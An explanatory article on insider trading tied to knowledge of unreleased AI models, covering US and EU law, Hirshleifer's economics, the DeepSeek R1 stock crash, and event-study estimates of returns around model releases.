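# Insider trading on knowledge of frontier AI progress

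## What insider trading is and why knowledge of AI progress can be worth money

Insider trading is buying or selling shares or other securities using important information that the public lacks, when using it breaks a duty. In the textbook case, a director learns that their own company's profits have collapsed and sells shares before the announcement.

An AI lab is a company or unit, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or DeepSeek, that develops the most capable AI models. Its staff know what the next model can do before anyone outside does. A new model can change the prospects of companies unconnected to the lab, such as a software firm whose product the model can replace, so someone who hears about the model early can make money trading those companies' shares. Whether that is a crime depends on whose information it was and what the trader had promised to do with it, and the law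 differs between the United States and the European Union.

### What US law requires

No US statute defines insider trading. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 bans deceptive devices in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and in 1942 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, issued Rule 10b-5 to put that ban into effect. The rule does not contain the words "insider trading". The SEC and the courts built the prohibition out of a general ban on fraud, which is why so many cases depend on who deceived whom.

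Michael, Griswold and colleagues, in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a July 2026 memorandum from the law firm Skadden, break the offence into these elements:

- a purchase or sale of securities;
- material nonpublic information, meaning information that is not public and that a reasonable investor would consider important when deciding whether to trade;
- a trade "on the basis of" that information;
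- breach of a duty of trust, which is a legal obligation, from a job, a contract or a relationship, not to use someone's confidential information for oneself;
- intent to deceive, which lawyers call scienter.

A shareholder who meant to sell but decides to hold after hearing good news in confidence has generally committed no offence, because the first element, a trade, is missing.

The phrase "on the basis of" has been harder to interpret. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, a trader only needs to have been aware of the information when they traded, but courts have not all agreed. Michael and colleagues contrast a 1993 decision of the federal appeals court in New York, which accepted knowing possession, with a 1998 Ninth Circuit decision, which required proof that the trader actually used the information. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so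 a defendant from either lab might at least try arguing that they would have made the same trade anyway.

### Insiders, outsiders and tips

Under the classical theory, a company insider breaks the law by trading the company's shares on confidential information learned on the job. The insider owes honesty to the shareholders, who are on the other side of the trade, and so must either disclose the information first or not trade. The theory would cover a Google DeepMind engineer who sees that an unreleased model beats everything on sale and buys shares in Alphabet, Google's listed parent, provided the news is big enough to matter to a company of Alphabet's size.

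The U.S. Supreme Court limited the theory in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York financial printer that typeset announcements of corporate takeover bids. The bidders left the target companies' names blank, or used false ones, until the night of the final printing. Chiarella deduced the targets from other details in the documents, bought their shares, and sold once the bids became public, making a little over $30,000 in 14 months. A jury convicted him on 17 counts, but the Supreme Court reversed because he had never dealt with the people who sold him the shares and was not their agent or adviser, so he had no duty to disclose what he knew. Under this ruling, a trader who knows more than the other side has to disclose it only if a relationship between them creates that duty.

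The government also argued that Chiarella had cheated the bidders who entrusted their plans to his employer. The Court declined to rule on that argument because the jury had never heard it, and the question stayed open for 17 years.

The U.S. Supreme Court closed it in *U.S. v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm that the British company Grand Metropolitan had hired for a possible bid for Pillsbury, the American food company. O'Hagan did no work on the deal. He bought Pillsbury shares and call options, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price by a set date and magnify gains and losses. When Grand Metropolitan announced its bid, he made more than $4.3 million. Like Chiarella, he owed no duty to the people who sold to him. But he had secretly used his firm's and its client's information for his own profit while pretending to be loyal to both, which the Court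 likened to embezzlement. This is called misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty owed to its source, even when the source is not the company whose shares are traded.

If trading on an AI secret is illegal, it would usually be because the trader deceived the source of the secret. Suppose an employee of an unlisted lab learns that its next model can do the bookkeeping that a listed software company sells, and buys put options on that company. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. The employee has no tie to the software company's shareholders, so the person deceived, if anyone, is the employer. Lawyers call this shadow trading, which means using one company's secret to trade the shares of another company that the secret also affects. The SEC took that idea to court in SEC v. Panuwat.

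The Court in *O'Hagan* accepted that a trader who tells the source beforehand commits no fraud under section 10(b), since the wrong lies in deceiving the source. Whether lab staff may trade therefore depends a good deal on what their employer has forbidden or knowingly allowed. The focus on deception also affects what a lab may do for itself. In a footnote to *Chiarella*, the Court approved an earlier ruling that a company planning a takeover may buy the target's shares before announcing its bid, because it has no relationship with the sellers (a separate statute caps how much it can buy unannounced). The same reasoning would cover a lab that bets on the effects of its own unreleased model, since it is using its own information, but not one that uses secrets a chip supplier or customer gave it in confidence.

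Tipping means passing confidential information to someone else who trades on it. The recipient usually has no duty of their own to anyone, so courts have to derive one from the tipper's. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, heard from a former employee that the insurance group Equity Funding was a massive fraud. He investigated and told clients, who sold, and the share price fell from $26 to under $15 in two weeks. The SEC censured him. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a recipient takes on the insider's duty only if the insider broke that duty by talking and the recipient knew or should have known it. The insider breaks it by talking for personal benefit, which can be money, a reputation that will raise later earnings, a favour in return, or a gift of the information to a friend or relative who trades. Dirks's informants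 gained nothing and wanted to expose a fraud, so they had broken no duty that he could take on.

In 2016, courts still disagreed about how much a tipper had to benefit from giving a tip as a gift. The D&O Diary (2016) reports that Bassam Salman made over $1.5 million on tips that came from a Citigroup investment banker, a relative by marriage, through the banker's brother. In another case, the appeals court in New York had held that a gift was not enough of a benefit unless the tipper stood to gain something of value. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Salman v. United States* (2016). According to Justia's summary of the case, the justices reasoned that giving a relative a tip to trade on is much like making the trade oneself and giving the relative the profits.

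A lab researcher who tells a brother a model's launch date, expecting him to trade on it, is in roughly the same position as the banker. A researcher who tells a reporter that the lab has hidden a dangerous test result is more like Dirks's informants, even if someone who hears of it then sells shares.

### Theft in the United States, possession in Europe

American law lets some traders profit from facts that nobody else could have known. Many people find this too lenient, but its defenders think markets are supposed to work this way. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine writes in *Insider Trading on War* (2026) that insider trading "is not about fairness; it is about theft". On this view, investors are meant to compete for information that others lack, and their trades move prices to reflect it. In *Dirks*, the Court argued that analysts, who question managers and dig out facts for a living,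 benefit every investor by making prices more accurate. Banning trading by anyone who learns something from an insider would, it reasoned, discourage that work. Chief Justice Burger, dissenting in *Chiarella*, agreed that people should profit from skill and hard work, but would not have let them profit from an advantage gained by unlawful means.

So an outside fund may trade on its conclusion that something large is coming if it got there by reading a lab's job advertisements, counting the power permits for its data centers and testing its public models every week. Lawyers call this kind of analysis a mosaic, which combines public facts with private ones too minor to matter alone. Michael and colleagues warn that the mosaic defence weakens if even one of the facts is both material and nonpublic, and that reasonable people disagree about what is material.

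One US rule applies even if the trader has breached no duty. Rule 14e-3 covers tender offers, which are public bids to buy a company's shares from their holders. It forbids anyone from trading on secret information about an offer if they know or should know that it came from the bidder, the target or people working for them. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *O'Hagan*. If a lab were planning to buy a listed company through a tender offer, its staff could not defend a trade by arguing that they had breached no duty.

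European law applies something close to that rule generally. The Market Abuse Regulation, published on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's law database, defines inside information as precise, unpublished information that relates "directly or indirectly" to a listed company or a financial instrument and would be likely to move the price significantly. The ban covers people who got the information through a job, a shareholding or a crime, as well as anyone else who has it and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. No breach of duty is necessary. According to the preamble, the purpose is to put investors on an equal footing, a principle that the US Supreme Court refused to read into American law. Under the preamble, a person who traded while holding inside information is also presumed to have used it, but can rebut this. Research based on public data remains allowed.

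Chiarella would very probably have lost under this regulation, and O'Hagan could not have avoided liability by telling his firm. The regulation lets people trade on knowledge of their own decision to trade, but knowledge of what one's unreleased model can do is different. On the wording alone, a lab that traded European shares on that knowledge could be liable even where American law might allow the trade. The dispute would be over whether the information was "precise". It has to be specific enough to support a conclusion about its effect on the price, and the text on EUR-Lex adds that an intermediate step in a drawn-out process can qualify by itself. Training a model is such a process, so a striking test result halfway through might well count.

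### Hirshleifer and the cotton gin

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, argued that an inventor might earn more from trading on an invention than from selling it. Hirshleifer thought economists had overlooked this second source of income when they held that inventors get too little reward because others copy them.

His argument begins with a toy economy in which everyone is identical. Each person has 100 units of corn today, and next year will have 200 units if conditions are good (probability 0.6) or 80 if they are bad (probability 0.4). People can trade claims that pay one unit of corn next year in one of those conditions and nothing in the other. With the preferences that Hirshleifer assumes, a good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a bad-year claim 0.5, the latter being dearer because corn is scarce in a bad year. Everyone's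 wealth is then

100 + (200 × 0.3) + (80 × 0.5) = 200.

Now one person learns privately that next year will be good, and converts all 200 into good-year claims at the old price, getting about 667 of them. When the news comes out, the price of those claims rises to 0.5, so the holdings are worth 333 and their owner is two-thirds richer. There is exactly as much corn as before, so the gain came at the neighbours' expense. If everybody had heard the news at once, prices would have moved before anyone could trade, and nobody would have gained. A single member would therefore pay a great deal to have this forecast first, even though the community as a whole should pay nothing for it.

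The forecast becomes useful to society once people can act on it. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn today to produce either 25 more units in a good year or 24 more in a bad one. At the old prices the bad-year investment looks better (24 × 0.5 = 12, against 25 × 0.3 = 7.5), so everyone makes it, and if the year turns out good they have wasted their corn. Publishing the forecast of a good year would let them switch to the other investment. But someone who alone knows the forecast makes the most money by keeping it secret, making the useless investment too, and selling the claims to it at the going price to people who don't know. The secrecy does no good to anyone else. However, a speculator who has already taken a position wants the news out, because the profit arrives only when prices move.

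Hirshleifer's next example is Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years and a lot of money trying to enforce the patent, largely without success. Whitney could also have profited by trading, because he was the first to know that the gin would change the prices of cotton, of land that could grow it and of the enslaved people who worked that land. It would also change the prospects of warehouses, shipping firms, textile makers and the competing wool trade. He apparently never traded on this knowledge.

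Hirshleifer separates an invention's technological effects, which are improvements in what people can produce, from its pecuniary effects, which are shifts of wealth as prices adjust. A patent pays the inventor out of the technological gains, while speculators profit from the price changes, and the two need not be similar in size. He remarks that a minor change in locomotives could send a new railway along a different route and enrich or ruin landowners along both routes. The private reward for finding something out early can therefore exceed the discovery's value to society.

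An AI lab is in Whitney's position, but with better markets to trade in. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lab's next model can answer customer-service calls a little more cheaply than the software of a listed company worth $20 billion. Suppose also that the model will save society $100 million in total, and that the company's shares will fall by a fifth when it is released. If the lab had shorted 5% of the company's shares, a $1 billion position, it would make $200 million, twice the social value of the model. The lab could also buy shares in a company that might gain from the release, such as one that runs call centers and could now cut its costs. Such a lab would also have a reason to choose what to release, and when, to benefit its trades.

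Hirshleifer noted limits to this argument, some of which apply less to AI labs. An inventor acting alone may have too little money to speculate with. This is hardly a problem for a large AI lab, though building a very large position moves the price against the trader. An inventor who would rather sell the information has to convince a buyer that it is real, which a lab can do by showing the buyer the model. The more serious limit is that someone can be right about a technology and still lose money trading on it, because other things also affect prices. Whitney could not be sure that cotton prices would fall, for example. Similarly, a model that needs fewer chips for each task might hurt chipmakers, or might make AI so cheap that people buy more chips than before.

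If *O'Hagan* had applied in the 1790s, it is fairly clear that Whitney could have traded on his secret, because it was his to use. A clerk in his workshop who quietly traded on it would have been stealing from him.

### What people in and around AI labs know

Four kinds of secret matter most, and a different group of people knows each one. The people and prices below are the likely ones for a large lab, but the details vary by company.

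| What they know | Who is likely to know it | Prices it could move |
|---|---|---|
| Test results of unreleased models | Researchers, executives, outside evaluators, government testers, customers with early access | Companies selling work that the model can now do; listed owners of rival labs |
| Release dates and prices | Product, legal and press staff, cloud companies that will host the model, launch partners | Competitors' shares; bets on the release itself |
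| Training failures and delays | Training and infrastructure teams, executives, directors, perhaps large investors | The lab's listed backers and suppliers; competitors |
| Orders for chips, data centers and power | Finance and purchasing staff, the suppliers' own staff, lenders | Chipmakers, cloud and data center companies, power producers |

Many of these people do not work for the lab. When a company shares secrets with an outside lawyer, accountant or consultant for its own business purposes, and expects them to stay secret, that outsider can take on an insider's duty to the company's shareholders, as the Court explained in *Dirks*. An evaluator testing a model for a listed company could take on this duty, while one working for a private lab would more likely owe a duty to the lab itself, under whatever agreement they had signed. AI agents that work with a lab's code and documents may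 come across the same secrets. Michael and colleagues found no reported case of insider trading by or through an AI model, and they expect regulators to look at the people who gave the model its access.

The last column contains hardly any shares in the labs themselves. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew up as private companies, and while a lab is private an insider cannot buy its shares through a broker. Staff can sometimes sell their shares in private deals. Section 10(b) covers securities whether or not an exchange lists them, so an employee who sells to an outside buyer while hiding a failed training run risks liability under the classical theory. These deals are occasional, and they mostly let insiders sell shares rather than buy them. An insider who wants to trade on news the same day will therefore have to look at suppliers, listed investors,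 competitors and the companies whose work the model can do.

Trading in another company's shares on a lab's secrets is harder to get right and, in the United States, harder to prosecute. The information has to be material to that other company, and a result that surprises a lab may have little effect on a conglomerate. The prosecutor has to show that the employee breached a duty to the lab. Secrets also differ in how directly they turn into money. To profit from a test score, a trader has to predict who will lose customers and how soon. A chip order is simpler, since it is revenue for a supplier named in the contract. A release date requires no such prediction if a prediction market offers an event contract on it, which pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if the stated event happens.

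## DeepSeek's R1 model and the hedge fund behind the lab

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI models run on, lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors were reacting to R1, a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a week earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran a hedge fund, and people soon asked whether the fund had bet on the fall.

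### From the release to the crash

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek let anyone download its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, found that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, at a far lower price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

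DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million in a technical paper of 26 December 2024, before R1's release. That figure alarmed investors more than any other. Taboga cites an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The closing prices below come from StatMuse, a data site.

| January 2025 | What happened | Nvidia's close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
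| Friday 17 | Last trading day before the release | $137.71 | +3.1% |
| Monday 20 | DeepSeek releases R1; US markets closed for a holiday | – | – |
| Tuesday 21 | AI newsletters start explaining R1 | $140.83 | +2.3% |
| Wednesday 22 | DeepSeek publishes a paper on R1; speakers at Davos mention the lab | $147.07 | +4.4% |
| Thursday 23 | Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, discusses DeepSeek publicly | $147.22 | +0.1% |
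| Friday 24 | US shares slip after a strong week | $142.62 | −3.1% |
| Monday 27 | Sell-off | $118.42 | −17.0% |
| Tuesday 28 | Partial rebound | $128.99 | +8.9% |

Nvidia ended the week of the release 3.6% higher than it began. On the Monday of the crash, a global index of chip companies fell 12%. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, reported that Constellation Energy, a power producer that had gained from demand for data centers, fell 20% that day. Meta, which buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers, rose 1.9%. Nvidia's shares rebounded after the crash, but by 3 February they had closed below their level on the day of the crash.

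### A week in which anyone could have traded

DeepSeek released the model on 20 January, almost a month after publishing the training cost. From then on, a reader who understood what these disclosures meant for Nvidia could have legally bet against its stock, relying only on a free download and two papers.

In hindsight, that reader could have done better than an insider at DeepSeek, who would have known how good R1 was but not when other investors would start to care. Someone who sold Nvidia short (borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply) at the close on Thursday 23 January would have made 19.6% by Monday's close, before costs. An insider who shorted on Friday 17 January would have made 14%, after a paper loss of about 7%. An insider who had instead bought put options with a strike price of $135, expiring on 24 January, would have lost the whole stake.

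The simplest explanation for the week's delay is that few investors were paying attention. Matt, who writes the newsletter *AI Street*, searched a database of earnings calls and other events at more than 13,000 companies and found that DeepSeek hardly came up before the Davos meeting. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) reports a burst of posts about DeepSeek around the release, at nearly the same time across a broad range of groups. But a record stock market loss would also make people post about DeepSeek, so the burst does not show how many of them had noticed R1 before the crash.

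Another explanation is that one blog post caused much of the crash. Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge fund analyst in Brooklyn, spent the Friday before it writing nearly 12,000 words on why Nvidia was overvalued, with DeepSeek's efficiency as one argument among several. According to MarketWatch, the number of people reading the post at once rose from 35 on Saturday morning to 1,500 that night, after well-known venture capitalists shared it. San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, had more of those readers than any other city, and Emanuel suspects that many were Nvidia employees who then sold their own shares. Some 819 million Nvidia shares changed hands on Monday, three and a half times Friday's volume, but nobody has shown how many of them employees sold.

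Emanuel could legally have shorted Nvidia before publishing, since the analysis was his own. He told MarketWatch that he never held a short position. After publishing, he charged hedge funds $1,000 an hour to discuss the analysis.

Other news may also have hidden the effect of R1 for a few days. Late on 21 January, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers. This was obviously good for Nvidia, and its shares rose 4.4% the next day. Vishnoi and Hsu (2025) reported in *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* that DeepSeek's app then climbed to the top of Apple's download rankings over the weekend. Investors could understand that ranking even if they could not judge a technical paper. These explanations are compatible, and daily prices cannot show how much each contributed.

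The week-long delay may have been a one-off. Taboga found that prices reacted almost immediately when another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Investors now watch for such releases, which leaves outsiders less time to trade on public information and makes advance knowledge of a release more valuable.

### Was the fall justified?

The usual explanation for the crash is that if a lab could train a leading model this cheaply, technology companies would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. The fall was probably larger because so many funds had made the same bet. The investment writer Byrne Hobart, whom Levine quotes in Money Stuff's *DeepSeek Disruption Has Its Upside* (2025), argued that big investors had bought AI shares as a group without hedging against a fall in the whole group.

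Many people in Silicon Valley thought investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. As Fortune (2025) summarised their objection the next day, cheap AI would spread, and running it at scale would still take powerful chips. So far they look right. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga. The Washington Post's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* reported that the shares were 58% above their level after the sell-off and quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the episode a "massive overreaction".

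Companies that use AI had reason to welcome the news. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, compared US firms with high and low exposure to generative AI around the release. The high-exposure firms earned an average abnormal return of 1.2% relative to the low-exposure firms. An abnormal return is the part of a price change that general market movements do not explain. An insider could also have made money by betting on the high-exposure firms, without having to predict how chip stocks would react.

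None of these figures isolates the effect of R1. Taboga warns that the crash overlapped with the company earnings season and does not try to separate their effects. Still, someone with advance knowledge of R1 could have made a large profit by shorting Nvidia for a day, but would have lost a lot of money by holding the position for a year, even though R1 was as good and as cheap to use as people thought.

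### Ackman's question about High-Flyer

In 2015 Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that picks trades with mathematical models rather than by judging companies one at a time. According to Ma, Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 for what acquaintances took to be a hobby. In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new, independent organisation for building large models DeepSeek, as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported at the time.

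After the crash, Bill Ackman, an American hedge fund manager, wondered on X whether DeepSeek's "hedge fund affiliate made a fortune" with short-dated put options on Nvidia, power companies and others. He added that this would be legal unless DeepSeek had lied about the cost. Levine playfully described the same idea in his newsletter, where a lab could build a cheap model, short every company that depends on AI being expensive, and then give the model away. The strategy resembles Hirshleifer's example of an inventor who earns more from the price changes an invention causes than from the invention itself.

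There is no public evidence that High-Flyer or Liang did this, and neither is known to have confirmed or denied it. When Ma's article appeared on the day of the crash, High-Flyer and DeepSeek had not responded to requests to interview Liang, but the requests were general, so the lack of response means little.

US disclosure rules could easily have missed such a bet, so the lack of evidence does not rule one out. Large investment managers have to report the US shares and options they hold at the end of each quarter, but not their short sales. A fund that bought puts in January and sold them the same month would not have had to report them.

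Levine thought the bet improbable, since a quantitative fund manager does not usually stake a great deal on one view about one industry. The timing also gives the theory little support, because the training cost had been in a public paper for a month, and holders of short-dated puts could not have counted on a blogger in Brooklyn to draw attention to it. DeepSeek's openness fits either explanation equally well, since a lab with a short position would want to publish everything and an open-source lab does so anyway.

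Zafar, in *NVIDIA Might Have Been A Short Seller Victim During DeepSeek Selloff*, described a podcast in which two investors speculated that short sellers had timed the news for a weekend of American football playoffs, perhaps with the Chinese state's help. They offered no trading records, and one admitted to enjoying conspiracy theories.

### Whether a lab may trade on its own model

If High-Flyer had made the bet, it would probably not have been insider trading under US law, because DeepSeek owed no duty to Nvidia's shareholders and the secret information was its own. Levine agreed in Money Stuff (2025), the day after his first column on the subject, but warned that the answer is perhaps less clear in other countries and that people would be angry anyway.

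The fund and the lab are separate organisations, however, and the secret belonged to the lab. High-Flyer would have needed DeepSeek's consent to trade on it, but the same person runs both, so consent would have been easy to arrange. By contrast, an outside investor who secretly trades on a confidential briefing about an unreleased model could be committing misappropriation, because the lab shared the news so that the investor could oversee or fund it. So could a founder who trades for a personal account and hides it from the lab's other owners.

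Labs also hold information that other companies gave them in confidence. If a chipmaker tells a lab that its next chip will be six months late, and the lab then shorts the chipmaker, the trade is based partly on the chipmaker's confidential information, even if the lab was already planning it because of its own new model. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-2, a promise to keep information confidential is enough to create a duty of trust. In 2009 a federal judge in Texas disagreed, in a case against the investor Mark Cuban, and held that the trader must also have promised not to use the information. An appeals court threw out that ruling the next year without settling the question, and a jury later found Cuban not liable. The dispute doesn't matter when a commercial contract includes both promises, as many do.

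Ackman's exception for misleading announcements is about ordinary fraud, which doesn't require an insider. If a lab shorts Nvidia and then knowingly lies about what its model cost, it has deceived investors in connection with a trade, which section 10(b) directly forbids.

Critics who doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs pointed to its hardware. Newcomer, a newsletter on start-ups, reported an estimate by the analysts at SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had spent much more than $500 million on hardware, and a claim by Wang and others that the lab had 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US export rules kept from China. But buying a cluster of chips costs more than using it for one training run. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered the training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments, though many people then repeated it as the full cost of R1. A prosecutor would have to show that DeepSeek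 deliberately gave a false number or deliberately left out something that made the number misleading. Nobody has shown this, though Taboga notes that the lab reported most of its cost figures itself and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

US law also forbids market manipulation, which includes trading meant to push a price up or down so that others will follow, such as flooding a thin early-morning market with sell orders. A lab that takes a short position and then publishes true results does not break this rule just because it hopes the price will fall. Some short sellers make their living by publishing accurate research on companies they have bet against. A lab gets into legal trouble if it exaggerates its results or tells the public it has no position when it has one.

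China's Securities Law, last overhauled in 2019, defines inside information as unpublished information about a company's business or finances, or information that would significantly affect the price of its securities. It bars people with access to such information, and people who obtained it illegally, from trading on it. The law covers trading abroad only if it disrupts China's markets and harms investors there, so a case over a bet against Nvidia in New York would be hard to bring.

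Trades inside China would carry more risk. On 27 January, shares in Merit Interactive, a mainland company that had said it used DeepSeek's model in marketing, rose by the daily limit. If someone at DeepSeek had bought shares before the release, a regulator could at least argue that news of R1 was inside information about Merit. The same law also forbids staff of financial institutions to trade, in breach of the rules, on other unpublished information they learn at work. Depending on how regulators classify a private fund, this ban might apply to High-Flyer's employees, though it does not apply to DeepSeek's.

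### Other labs

There is no documented case of an AI lab trading on knowledge of its own unreleased model. The closest thing to a plan came from DeepMind, which began talks with the asset manager BlackRock in late 2015 about using AI to trade. DeepMind later continued alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers, and people familiar with the project say its system sometimes beat the market in simulations before the work fizzled out. The project tried to forecast prices from market data, not to bet on the effects of DeepMind's next release.

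Levine suggests that disruptive companies rarely short their rivals partly because people find it distasteful and partly because founders don't think of it. The large American labs face a more practical obstacle, because the companies they could most profitably bet against include their chip suppliers, cloud hosts and shareholders. These companies would be unlikely to keep sharing their plans with a lab that was shorting them.

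## How share prices and bond yields moved around AI model releases

Nvidia's fall after the release of DeepSeek's R1 was an extreme case. Economists estimate what advance knowledge of a release is usually worth by using event studies, which compare how prices moved around a set of dates with how they would probably have moved anyway. The best available estimate is that someone who knew the date of a major release could have made about 1% in three days on average, but would have lost money on roughly one trade in three. A few individual announcements moved companies' shares by more than ten times as much.

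### How an event study works

The researcher first estimates a share's normal returns. Using daily returns from a period well before the event, they fit the line

normal return = α + β × market return

where β is how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market is flat. Subtracting the normal return from the actual one leaves the abnormal return. Take a hypothetical share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. On a day when the market falls 1%, its normal return is −1.2%, so if it actually falls 5%, its abnormal return is −3.8%.

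Next, the researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a window of days around the event. If the same share had an abnormal return of +0.3% the day before, −3.8% on the day and −0.5% the day after, its three-day total is −4.0%. A short window can miss a reaction that starts early or arrives late, while a long one includes price moves caused by unrelated news.

Finally, the researcher averages these totals over many events and tests whether chance could explain the average. The usual test computes a t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the totals divided by the square root of the number of events. If the events had no effect, the t-statistic would be above 2 or below -2 only about one time in twenty. Halving the standard error takes four times as many events, which is a problem here because there have been few major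 AI releases.

### Shares around 65 model releases

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied 65 AI model releases between March 2024 and March 2026. They built a weekly index of growth in AI use from the usage data of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They measured each company's exposure by how strongly its share price had moved with the index over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market. For each release, they ranked US companies by exposure and calculated the return from buying the top fifth and shorting the bottom fifth, giving larger companies more weight.

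Exposure in this sense has little to do with whether a company sells technology. AppLovin, whose software places advertisements in apps, had the highest average exposure in the S&P 500, and the travel company Expedia was also near the top. AMD, which designs AI chips, had one of the most negative exposures. A trader who relied on company descriptions would have picked quite different shares, so the results below apply to someone who had both the release date and these exposure estimates.

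The table shows the average abnormal return of the top fifth minus that of the bottom fifth, with t-statistics in parentheses. The frontier releases came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the others came from companies such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. The stricter adjustment also removes returns associated with a company's size, valuation, profitability, investment and recent share performance.

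| Days counted (release day = 0) | Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | Market only | 1.089% (2.21) | 0.285% (0.86) |
| −1 to +1 | Stricter | 0.609% (1.62) | 0.281% (1.19) |
| 0 to +1 | Market only | 0.675% (1.78) | 0.194% (0.78) |
| 0 to +5 | Market only | 1.225% (2.12) | 0.705% (1.75) |
| 0 to +5 | Stricter | 0.932% (1.80) | 0.251% (0.72) |

Investors seem to have responded mainly to the leading labs, but the gap between 1.089% and 0.285% is uncertain. Its t-statistic is only about 1.4 if the two sets of releases are independent. The stricter adjustment also cuts the three-day frontier figure to 0.609%, which could be due to chance. One likely reason for the smaller figure is that the highly exposed companies had already been rising for a year, and shares that have risen recently often keep rising regardless of model releases.

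With so few events, other news adds a lot of noise. Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025, so the three-day window ran from Friday to Tuesday, in the middle of a crash over US tariffs. The S&P 500 fell 6% on the Friday alone. An event study can correct for this only if shares keep responding to the market as they did before, which they often don't in a crash.

### What a trader could expect on $100,000

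Suppose a trader has $100,000 and knows that a leading lab will release a model in two days. They buy $100,000 of highly exposed shares, short $100,000 of the least exposed ones, and close both positions at the end of the day after the release. At the market-adjusted average of 1.089%, they can expect to make $1,089 before costs.

How often the trade loses money depends on how much returns vary from one release to the next. Dividing the average return of 1.089% by the t-statistic of 2.21 gives a standard error of 0.493%, and multiplying that by the square root of 29, the number of releases, gives a standard deviation of about 2.65% per release. If returns follow a bell curve, a trade with this average and standard deviation loses money 34% of the time. For a release by one of the other companies, the same calculation gives an average gain of $285 and a loss 44% of the time.

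Borrowing makes the position larger but not more reliable. The second column below is for a trader who holds five times as much on each side, which an ordinary US brokerage account would not allow but a hedge fund could arrange. The assumed costs are 0.05% for each purchase or sale and 6% annual interest on the borrowed cash.

| | No borrowed cash | Five times the position |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain before costs | $1,089 | $5,445 |
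| Assumed costs | $200 | $1,200 |
| Average gain after costs | $889 | $4,245 |
| Chance of a loss | 37% | 37% |
| Loss exceeded one time in twenty | $3,500 | $17,600 |

Allowing for the standard error, the true average gain before costs and borrowing could plausibly be anywhere from about $100 to $2,100. A trader would also have made part of that gain without inside knowledge. Borri and colleagues found that the same strategy earned 0.343% a week outside the weeks of frontier releases, or about 0.2% in three days. Before any adjustment, it earned 1.127% over the three days around a frontier release, so knowing the date was worth about 0.9%, or $900.

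Someone who could repeat the trade would do better, because wins and losses would partly cancel out. OpenAI made nine of the 29 frontier releases in a little under two years. If its releases were typical, an employee who traded on all nine without borrowing would have expected to make about $8,000 after costs, with roughly a one in six chance of losing money overall. That is a poor reward for risking prosecution and the loss of a career. A fund making the same trades with $1 billion could expect to make $80 million if its trades did not move prices.

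### Anthropic's announcements of early 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. One of them reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements (Goodman, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*). Shares in companies that sell such services fell sharply the following Tuesday. LegalZoom lost 19.7%, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer about 13%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, was down nearly 18% during the day; Goodman puts its loss at about 15%. The S&P 500 fell 0.84%.

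Software shares were already falling when the plug-ins came out, though many investors blamed the plug-ins for the losses. The Edge Singapore reported that a large software fund lost 4.6% that Tuesday, its sixth daily fall in a row, after dropping 15% in January. That run of losses began three days before the plug-ins came out. Earlier in the week, a Canadian bank had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*.

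As with R1, anyone could have traded between the announcement and the crash. A trader who read about the legal plug-in over the weekend could have shorted Thomson Reuters on Monday without a source at Anthropic.

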